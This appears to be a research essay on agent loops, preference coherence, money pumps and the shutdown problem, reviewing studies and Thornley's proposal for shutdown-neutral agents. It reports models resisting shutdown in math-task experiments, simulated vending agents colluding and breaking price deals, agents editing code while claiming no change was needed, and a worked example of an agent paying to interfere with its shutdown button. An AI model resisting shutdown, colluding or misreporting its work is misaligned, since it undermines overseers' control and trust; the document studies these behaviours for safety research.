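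Like Rabinowicz's persistent trader, the developer in this experiment keeps asking after a refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit the short programs after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model. It then complied with later requests and changed the equivalent of 6.69 times the original code, more than any other model changed after its first refusal. But it seldom restored code it had deleted. GPT-5.4-mini restored deleted code most often, about 1.3 times per program.

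Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn in which they said that no change was needed. For Opus 4.8 on the coursework, 71.7% of the turns with such a statement also contained an edit. But the researchers found these statements by searching for key phrases, and when they checked the search, they counted any match in a turn with an edit as a false match. They therefore counted the same turns as contradictions by the agent in one calculation and as search errors in the other. Some of the contradictions are probably real, but the percentage is unreliable.

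A repeated request also suggests that the user wants more changes, so this experiment provides little evidence about what agents do when left alone. *Termination Lag* (2026) studied agents fixing faults without anyone prompting them to continue. The first edit was already correct in 38–82% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and the benchmark. The agents then kept working, mostly to check the result. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and finished with a wrong one.

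Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, have a finer measure of lost ground. Let D be the share of a known correct fix that is still missing from the code, and let M be the lowest value D has reached so far. The backtracking at any moment is

B = D − M.

If a fix needs four changes, an agent that has made three of them has D = 0.25. If it then removes two, D rises to 0.75 while M stays at 0.25, so B, the difference, is 0.5. Across about 154,000 runs by 38 models, Gupta and colleagues found that model families with similar success rates had different patterns of backtracking. The measure compares the code only with fixes the researchers already have, so an agent that switches from one good approach to an equally good one may appear to be backtracking if nobody has recorded the second.

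### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent can depart from its plan and still pursue its goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over several hours, with about a thousand model calls and several compactions. A language model then judged samples of their actions. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. But all of its sampled actions still served the assigned game, and most of the departures were for work it took on after writing the plan.

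Studies of goal drift test whether an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to drop it. However, when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too.

Simulated businesses test the same ability over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the vending-machine test that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. It may have abandoned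 its plan, but it could equally have been trying to win customers. In *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, the best agent finished with only 27.3% of the human participants' average assets.

Loops and reversals haven't prevented agents from finishing very large jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, much of it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents working in parallel rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, with two critical reviews of every change before it was saved. They then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

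Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model. But Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version is in use. The job had an unusually clear target, because the old program determined what each part of the new one had to do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had called for doubling output with the help of AI. The number of proposed changes per developer rose to 1.8 times its earlier level, while the number that reversed earlier changes rose to only 1.4 times, so reversals didn't become a larger share of the work. He et al. caution that many defects don't lead to reversals, and that the extra volume of changes lowers the share that are reversals. The figures also leave out anything an agent tried and undid before submitting its change,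 so agents could still have wasted many steps within each run.

### Do models have cyclic preferences?

A cycle in strict preferences needs at least three options, so it can't explain why the agent clicked back and forth between two entries. The agent's preference may have changed between clicks, or there may be another cause. The repeated search for a server doesn't involve a switch at all. *CANDID* (2026) describes a control system for computer-use agents. The system checks for repeating patterns of two to four actions, and only the patterns of three or four could come from a cycle in strict preferences.

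*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for cycles more directly by asking models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. It found that larger models chose more decisively and violated transitivity less often, and that a single scale of utility predicted their choices better.

Fewer cycles may just mean less noise, however. Suppose a model really ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e, independently of the others. Its three answers form a circle if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The probability of a circle is therefore

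(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

With an error rate of 10%, 9% of such triples form a circle. A model that answered at random would produce a circle 25% of the time. So counting circles in single answers can't show that a model has cyclic preferences. A model that becomes more decisive will also produce fewer circles, even if its underlying ranking stays the same.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) allows for such errors by asking each question many times. Five models compared violations of seven moral principles, two at a time, and judged which was worse. A model passes the weakest test if its choices agree with some ranking of the principles at least half the time for every pair. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, but only 8 did so decisively. The results also depended on the order of the options and the severity of the violations.

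A model can fail this test even if its preferences are never cyclic on any one occasion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's answers come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses one of the gardener's three rankings each time, with equal probability: sun (A, B, C), view (B, C, A) or soil (C, A, B). It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so its answers as a whole form a cycle. It would never complete the cycle if it kept one ranking for a whole task, but it might if it drew a new one at each step.

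The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of their choices but also responded to irrelevant features of the menu. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models divided money equally in simple allocation games, but that changes in framing, such as hiding the social context, could alter their preferences. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory, and considerably fewer when models reasoned longer before answering. According to the same review, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that one can build money pumps against models with intransitive choices. These pumps require someone to choose the offers, so the result doesn't tell us how often models lose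 value through their own sequence of choices.

Gaps are harder to detect than cycles. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but acknowledge that decisive answers might still be arbitrary. A model that must choose between law and music will name one even if it can't rank them. The souring test is more informative. If a model reliably prefers a higher salary, but a $1,000 pay cut in law doesn't change how often it picks law over music, this suggests a gap. Very noisy answers could give the same result, so researchers would have to repeat the test with larger pay cuts.

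An agent might not act on its preferences even if it ranks them reliably in a questionnaire. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that earlier studies usually told models explicitly how to act. That makes it hard to tell whether a model was acting on a preference or following an instruction.

### Four other explanations

An agent may repeat a step because it has lost the record of taking it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 300 records, reconstructed as they stood just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each record, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled eight actions from the model for each version. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the record included it and 48.8% of the time when the record didn't. Because the versions were otherwise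 identical, this is strong evidence that missing information causes repetition.

The same thing has happened by accident during training. *T1* (2026) describes a case in which a wrong setting caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Lost information can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with the full record. *Vending-Bench* likewise found no direct link between breakdowns and a full memory. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents still had problems after compaction even when they could look up earlier results again. In the same paper, discarding the oldest part of the record sometimes worked about as well as summarising it.

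Random variation could account for some of the remaining loops. If each of 12 steps had an independent 3.3% chance of being a repeat, then 1 − 0.967¹², or about 33%, of runs would contain at least one. That is close to the 29.0% that Chen and colleagues measured with the full record, where runs averaged about 12 steps. But independent repeats would rarely come in long series, and the looping runs under compaction contained 6.5 repeated actions on average, so although chance may start a loop, something else keeps it going.

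An agent may loop because its record hasn't changed, which leads it to make the same choice again. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied an agent that had to open a mechanical puzzle with interlocking parts. Action loops correlated with lower success (−0.69), and the agent tended to loop less when errors were added to what it saw. The errors may have pushed it out of its routine.

Agents can also misread what happened. The vending agents that wrongly thought their stock had arrived went on to make choices that would have been reasonable if it had. Gupta and colleagues warn that the harness can cause such mistakes, for example by cutting out the line that reports a failed test when it shortens a long output.

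The last possibility is a habit from training. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of running a repeated call. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. A habit of doing what the user asks could also explain why the agents in *Your Wish Is My Commit* kept editing clean code. GPT-5.5 still did this when given more time to reason, and at higher reasoning settings it undid and redid more of its own work.

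### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could give a coding agent three working versions of the same function. From best to worst, the versions rank A, B, C on speed, B, C, A on readability, and C, A, B on memory use. The instructions ask the agent to leave the program in its best state, and each switch between versions uses part of a limited budget. The researchers would first ask the model to compare each pair many times, varying the labels and the order of presentation. They would then run the agent on the task, varying one experimental condition at a time.

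| Explanation | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Restore earlier choices and the reasons for them | Switching falls |
| Random variation | Use the most common of many sampled actions at each step | Switching falls |
| Misread feedback | Report the result of each edit in one plain sentence | Switching falls |
| Habit | Make the three versions identical except for their names | Switching continues |
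| Several rankings | Ask for all three comparisons in one session | Each session gives a consistent order, but the order varies |
| Preferential gap | Make one version slightly slower | The agent still chooses either |
| Cyclic preferences | Restore the record and clarify the feedback | Switching continues in one direction, from A to C to B to A |

The second row needs care. If a model draws on the three rankings above, its most common answers to the questions will form a cycle. Choosing by majority at every step would then make a model that cycles only sometimes do so every time. The session test can reveal this, although a model may also adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

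The agent should also make the decision without anyone asking for further changes. If it keeps switching in one direction, pays for each switch out of its budget and gives the same circular answers in separate comparisons, cyclic preferences would be the best explanation. None of the loops above meets that standard.

### What has helped

Chen and colleagues compared many remedies on the same 300 tasks with Qwen3-8B. All the rows except the first use a shortened record.

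| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summary only | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Dropping older history | 65.3% | 18.0% | 16.1 |
| Looking up old steps in a stored record | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
| Blocking exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflecting when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Training on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
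| Training with examples from other tasks too | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Agents solved the most tasks with longer memory, and storing old steps recovered part of that benefit. Summaries still led to loops in 52.0–62.7% of runs even when they explicitly listed past actions, so the form of the memory matters. In a quarter of the runs with compaction, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

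Loop detection is common and takes little computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting the number of steps, checking for duplicate calls and checking that the agent's state is still changing. A detector that checks only actions may interrupt useful work, so *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state. After too many repeats, another model takes over for at most two actions. Blocking exact repeats barely raised the number of solved tasks in the table, perhaps because a block doesn't give the agent another action to try.

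The training method in the last two rows of the table does give the model an alternative to looping. It pairs each looping action with the first different, non-looping action the model took later in the same run, and trains the model to prefer the later one. Loops almost disappeared and runs became two-thirds shorter, but the share of tasks solved rose by less than one percentage point when the training examples came only from CodeGym. For this small model, most loops seem to have wasted steps without affecting whether it solved the task. The larger Qwen3-32B gained more, from 37.7% to 44.8% of tasks solved. The method helped less in some other settings. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the model trained on mixed examples still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%, and solved slightly fewer tasks than before.

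Written plans help if they are good and the agent is regularly reminded of them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan raised the number of problems solved, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. Regular reminders of the standard plan reduced departures from it. The web agent that repeated 21% of its actions still repeated 19% when it wrote a full plan in advance.

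*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested a separate store for an agent's commitments in an interactive game. By the study's measure, the rate of goal abandonment was 0% with the store and 100% without it, but the 100% figure comes from only two usable runs of one game.

There is less direct evidence that saving progress helps. It should matter most on long tasks, as it did for the gardener whose plants had to start rooting again each time she dug up the bed. The Bun agents saved each reviewed change, but nobody ran the same project without saving them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* includes an instruction to save a checkpoint before each experiment and restore it if the idea fails, but the researchers didn't test it. The results of *Termination Lag* suggest that a saved copy would recover at most the 1–8% of runs in which an agent found a correct fix and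 then lost it, and only if the agent could tell which copy was correct.

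## What this implies for agents that plan over long horizons

An agent that repeats or undoes its own steps has less of its budget left for the task, so its developers have a reason to train the habit out of it. Some writers on AI safety go further and expect capable AI systems to end up acting as expected-utility maximisers, because any other kind of agent can lose something for nothing. People in the field call this the coherence argument.

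An expected-utility maximiser gives each possible state of the world, s, a probability p(s), and each outcome a number u, its utility. It values an action by adding up

p(s) × u(outcome of the action in s)

over all the states, and it takes the action with the highest total. It needn't do this sum explicitly, as long as it chooses as if it had.

### From wasted journeys to utility functions

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives an example with no exploiter, in which someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He thinks competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving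 AI could inspect its own design for every possible weakness and would fix those that didn't require too many resources.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives an example of a loss from inconsistent exchange rates. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. If she had kept to one rate, she would have refused at least one of these trades.

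The argument matters for safety because a system that maximises utility over a long period usually has a reason to keep running. Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it couldn't win any more games.

To get from wasted journeys to this robot, we need four separate claims:

1. Any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser could lose something for nothing in some series of choices.
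2. Such series come up often enough to matter.
3. The agent, or whoever trains it, notices the loss.
4. The remedy is to change the agent's preferences, and not only how it plans.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers often cite "coherence theorems" to support the claim that loss is possible. Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown proposal Petersen was defending, argues that no theorem establishes that claim.

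The best-known candidate is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which doesn't mention losses. It shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when A is likely enough, and prefers B to the gamble when C is likely enough.

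The Complete Class Theorem does mention them. Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the summer will be wet or dry, and has three plans:

| Plan | Value if wet | Value if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Potatoes | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between rice and millet is worth 5 on average in either kind of summer, so it beats potatoes. Potatoes also never maximise expected utility, because whatever the probability of rain, either rice or millet has an expected utility of at least 5. The theorem generalises this connection between avoiding dominated plans and maximising expected utility. But the example assumes from the start that the farmer has a utility for every result, and Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

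Yudkowsky replied in the comments that money pumps can fill this gap. If an agent has cyclic preferences, he can charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If it can't compare two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction helps him complete a pump, since the agent has no preference against the swap. Adding the Complete Class Theorem would then give at least one coherence theorem.

Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cycles, while transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity without a cycle. Another commenter tried to pump such an agent by letting it choose between A and C. If it takes C, it then pays a penny to get B and another to get A. But an agent that foresees this knows it is choosing between A and A less two pence, so it takes A. In general, an agent with gaps can avoid the loss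 by remembering what it has turned down, as the graduate did.

Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a powerful agent that doesn't fit expected utility theory and doesn't lose out. He said a rock avoids losing anything it wants only because it doesn't want anything. Thornley's replies included an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for a slightly better version of B. An agent that made the first two swaps because it was indifferent would have accepted the third. A critic replied that this one run could still be explained if the agent likes A best and took a roundabout route to it. We would have to offer the same agent different choices to find the gap in its preferences.

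Thornley seems right that "avoids dominated plans" implies "maximises expected utility" only with further premises. Even someone who accepts all of Gustafsson's money pumps has none that works against an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance, however tiny, of some disaster, but it gets a lower risk in return, so it isn't paying for nothing.

### What counts as going in a circle

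An agent's choices may also look wasteful only because we have misdescribed what it wants. The person who kept paying to travel, for example, wanted the journey itself. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) describes a similar agent that pays $150 for a round trip through three cities. If its preferences are about whole histories of the world, it may like histories that contain a round trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* extends this point to every possible course of behaviour, since each is ranked highest by some utility function.

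Requiring an agent to care only about states of the world at a single time would exclude some sensible goals. Ngo's example is a writer who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. We couldn't tell whether she had succeeded from the state of the world at any one time. Strictly speaking, the traveller doesn't return to the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip.

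*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the argument against this kind of objection. In practice, we can often tell from an assigned task which differences matter. A user who asks a coding agent to repair a program doesn't want it to rewrite the same function six times, and can count those steps as wasted even if some strange utility function would reward them. But this supports only the prediction that developers will train agents to waste less of what users care about. An agent could learn to do this without having a single utility function of its own.

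### Would a capable agent repair itself?

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid every such loss. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences just as the gardener's three criteria do. Either companies lose little from these circular preferences, or voting has advantages that outweigh the loss.

Bales also argues that protection against money pumps is worth less than it seems. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have the right things to trade. An exploiter who can't use a pump may still be able to cheat the agent with false information or threaten it. These are good reasons not to worry much about traders, but they don't apply to self-pumping. The gardener can lose three hours on a flower bed even if nobody else knows her preferences. If an agent's ordinary work leads it round the circle,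 the benefit of a repair depends on how often that happens and how much the agent loses each time.

Repairs also take effort that could go into something more useful, such as better knowledge of the task. In many realistic problems, computing exactly what maximises expected utility is impossible. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines Omohundro's paper, points out that even if an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser can lose assets to other agents or to its environment, this doesn't show that it will be driven to become one.

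Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He adds that a much more intelligent machine could still look coherent to people, because they might not notice its remaining mistakes. This is a reason to expect fewer obvious losses, but we can't infer from it how the machine avoids them.

Bales describes another problem for an AI that trains its own successor. Suppose the first system has the gardener's preferences, so it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could remove the cycle by training its successor to prefer A to C. But the successor would then move the bed from C to A, which the first system would consider a wasted hour and a worse garden. Reversing either of the other two preferences would cause the same problem with that pair. The first system might do better to leave the preferences alone and train its successor to stop after one move.

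Recent results don't yet show that training turns agents into expected-utility maximisers. Larger models answer more consistently, possibly only because they make fewer random errors. Training nearly eliminated a small model's loops on CodeGym, but it could have done so whether or not the model's preferences between finished results were coherent.

### An agreement to fill the gaps

Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences would be less useful if agents had a reason to get rid of the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that they do. Wentworth had earlier suggested treating an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The committee prefers one option to another only if every member does.

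Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. Leaving out the best and worst toppings, on which they agree, their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have a mushroom pizza, John will veto a swap for anchovy. If they have an anchovy pizza, David will veto a swap for pepperoni.

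Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, anchovy becomes much less likely, and David's average falls from 2.6 to 2.2. So they agree that John will give up his veto for certain, while David will give his up with a probability of one in four.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
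|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| They make the agreement | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Anchovy is as likely as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both men are better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones, and that this reason remains until the agent behaves like a utility maximiser.

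They acknowledge that their committee ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it makes the agreement. This might fit a shortsighted system with a farsighted designer, but it is odd for a single agent. They also acknowledge that the members have to agree about which offers are likely and may need to update the agreement as they learn more.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley's main objection is that the argument considers only "a myopic veto rule". An agent that plans doesn't have to refuse every swap one of its members dislikes. In the example, it could decide at the start to accept anchovy whenever it holds mushroom, and pepperoni a quarter of the time when it holds anchovy. This plan gives it the same chances of each topping as the agreement does. The agent has a gap between the two options at each swap, so it never acts against a preference. It can also keep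 both gaps for the next pizza.

So the example gives the agent a reason to plan but not to change its preferences. This fits Petersen's result that agents can keep gaps in their preferences without following dominated plans. An agent that couldn't plan or keep a record might still gain by settling its preferences in advance. An agent that works for hours on one task is less likely to be in that position if its records last.

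### What more steps change

The measured ability of agents to work on their own has risen quickly. The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. The second figure is only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An agent may also spend much more or less time on a task than a person would.

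A longer run gives an agent more chances to lose value and more reason to prevent the losses. Suppose an agent makes a pointless change once in every 200 steps, and each one wastes two steps. It loses about 10 steps in a run of 1,000. If finding and fixing the cause takes 50 steps, the repair saves more steps than it uses only in runs longer than 5,000 steps. But a developer who makes the repair once saves those steps in every later run of every copy. Agents may therefore become less wasteful mostly through training, without having to notice their own losses.

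The same calculation applies to better records, saved progress and habits of keeping to a plan. A longer horizon makes all of these more valuable, so it doesn't specifically favour changing the agent's preferences. But an agent with cyclic preferences can keep to a plan only by eventually refusing something it prefers, as the resolute gardener did in autumn. An agent with gaps in its preferences never has to do that if it knows its choices in advance. Over a long run, we should therefore expect more pressure to remove cycles than gaps.

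Long runs also make these remedies harder to use. The agent has more to remember, its summaries may leave out the options it refused, and new options appear that it couldn't have included in its plan. Foresight can also cause a loss, as it did for the gardener, who spent her hour in winter only because she knew what she would do in spring. An agent that plans over months may face more problems of this kind than one that looks only one step ahead.

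### Gaps that keep an agent willing to stop

Whether gaps survive matters because some researchers want to use them to keep AI systems safe. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose an agent earns coins in a run that lasts one hour if someone shuts it down early and two hours otherwise. It can leave the shutdown button alone, or pay one coin to make an early shutdown less likely.

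| | Chance of a one-hour run | Coins in one hour | Coins in two hours | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Pay to interfere | 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins will pay. Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out with its assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses it, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to get when someone does. The result assumes, among other things, that the agent uses backward induction and is indifferent to tampering with the button for its own sake, so an agent that objected to tampering as such could escape it.

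If the agent's preferences were complete, it would leave the button alone only if the two prospects were exactly equal in value, and one extra coin could make them unequal. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences that satisfy a condition called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Such an agent prefers ten coins in two hours to nine coins in two hours, but has a gap between any one-hour trajectory and any two-hour trajectory.

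In the table, such an agent compares each column of coins separately. Paying would cost it a coin whether the run lasts one hour or two, so it leaves the button alone. POST doesn't settle every choice between gambles, so *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses other conditions as well to prove that the agent will be neutral about how long it runs. This means, roughly, that the agent ignores how likely each length is and tries to do well at whatever length it gets.

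*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences. The person sends the instruction along with those preferences. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about whether to shut down and preferences about everything else don't depend on each other.

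### What the experiments have found

To train agents to be neutral, Thornley and his colleagues use a reward called DReST, which gives an agent less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent earns the most by varying the length and doing well each time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.), simple agents that moved around a grid learned to do both.

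A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), tested whether this behaviour carries over to new situations. According to an update of 7 October 2026, agents trained with DReST were 11% or 17% more useful on new tests than agents trained with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also trained four language models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and report that these were also useful and neutral in contexts not seen in training.

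The update corrects the earlier language-model results, some of which depended partly on the order in which the models saw the options. The researchers repeated the experiments with larger models, random ordering and time for the models to reason before answering. An earlier summary reported that training roughly halved the average probability that two models would give something up to influence when shutdown happened, but those figures are weak evidence because they predate the correction.

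An agent that chooses at random between a short run and a long one might only be indifferent between them, which researchers could check with the souring test. Offering the agent influence over shutdown in exchange for something it values tests what matters for safety more directly.

Thorstad argues that the technical solutions reduce performance too much, and questions whether the danger is large enough to justify this. He discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a list of math problems, that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models how to comply, the models stopped resisting.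 The study shows that an agent may resist shutdown merely because it would interrupt a task, but shows little about what an agent would do in a catastrophe, since the task involved no serious harm.

### If the gaps close

A POST agent prefers ten coins in two hours to nine in two hours, but can't rank either against five coins in one hour. Wentworth and Lorell see their argument as bad news for proposals like Thornley's, because POST creates the gaps in preference that they expect an agent to fill. If the agent filled the gap between short and long runs, it would probably come to prefer one of them. It would then have a reason to prevent shutdown if it preferred long runs, or to cause shutdown if it preferred short ones.

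Here too, an agent that plans ahead can avoid ending up with nine coins when it could have had ten, without ranking a one-hour run against a two-hour run. It also can't complete the series of swaps, because once it has shut down after one hour, nobody can offer it a two-hour run.

The rule that protects the agent could also make it less neutral about how long it runs. Suppose it turns down a two-hour run with ten coins because it might choose a one-hour run later. If its later options are two hours with nine coins or one hour with five, the rule requires it to choose one hour. A different history could push it towards two hours. The agent can make these choices without acting against a preference, but with a long enough history it might lean towards one length in many of the situations it meets. Petersen proves that some gaps will remain, but not that the gap about shutdown will be among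 them.

Ordinary training may threaten an agent's neutrality more than any agreement the agent makes with itself. If a developer trains a neutral agent further on long tasks and rewards it only for finishing them, the agent gets no reward when it is shut down early. It could then learn to prefer long runs even if its gaps had never caused it a loss. Developers could keep using DReST throughout training, or leave shutdown out of the later tasks, though the agent might still learn to avoid other interruptions. Researchers could test whether neutrality lasts by training an agent with DReST, giving it ordinary training on long tasks, and then offering it the chance to pay a coin to keep running.
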